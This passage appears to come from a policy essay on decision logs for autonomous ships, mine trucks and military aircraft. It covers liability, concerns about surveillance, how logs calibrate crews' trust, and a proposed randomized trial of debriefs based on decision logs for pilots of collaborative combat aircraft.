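Fear of blame can make decision logs less useful as proof. A log typically records an operator's exact command and its time to the second, but it records a neural network's choice only as numbers that are hard to interpret. So the evidence against the operator will be clearer than the evidence against the software, even if the software was more at fault. Operators who expect this may give fewer commands or leave the system switched off. Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* predicts that liability will also reach remote operators and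 software developers, so companies too will have reason to be careful about what they record and share.

Logs can record events that people do not report. One mine, for example, learned from recorded data that a driver had cut in front of an autonomous truck. This makes logs valuable for safety, but workers may regard them as surveillance. Armed forces could reduce that concern by keeping safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones, as military aviation often does. This separation would be harder to maintain after a fatal accident, when families and courts also want the log.

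Even if all four premises hold, the log may show that the system is worse than crews had thought. Their trust should then fall, at least until engineers correct the fault. A good log makes crews' trust better calibrated, so it raises that trust only when they had trusted the system too little.

### Evidence that logs change what crews do

The F-16 study comes closest to direct evidence, because pilots said that a recording of Auto GCAS saving an aircraft had persuaded them to trust it. But the recording showed only the successful outcome, not how the software reached its decision, and the study could not separate the recording's effect from that of other changes. Hobbs and colleagues describe evidence from a system's development as integral to trust in it, which is a reasonable design principle but not a measured result.

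The simulator studies of ship encounters and the experiments with displays tested people's reactions during a task. They did not test whether crews who later learned from a log why the machine had surprised them relied on it differently from crews who never found out. That comparison would be the most useful, because a log can affect reliance only from the next mission on.

Squadrons that fly with collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) could test whether debriefs based on decision logs change how pilots treat the aircraft. After each surprising turn, half of the pilots, chosen at random, would get a short debrief based on the log, and the others would get the usual debrief. Researchers would record how close each pilot let the aircraft come on later flights and how often they overrode it. If the log debriefs cut overrides from 30 percent of surprising turns to 20 percent, the study would need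 about 290 such turns in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if a few pilots supplied most of them. The study should also count how many overrides were necessary, because the debriefs could discourage pilots from overriding a faulty aircraft.
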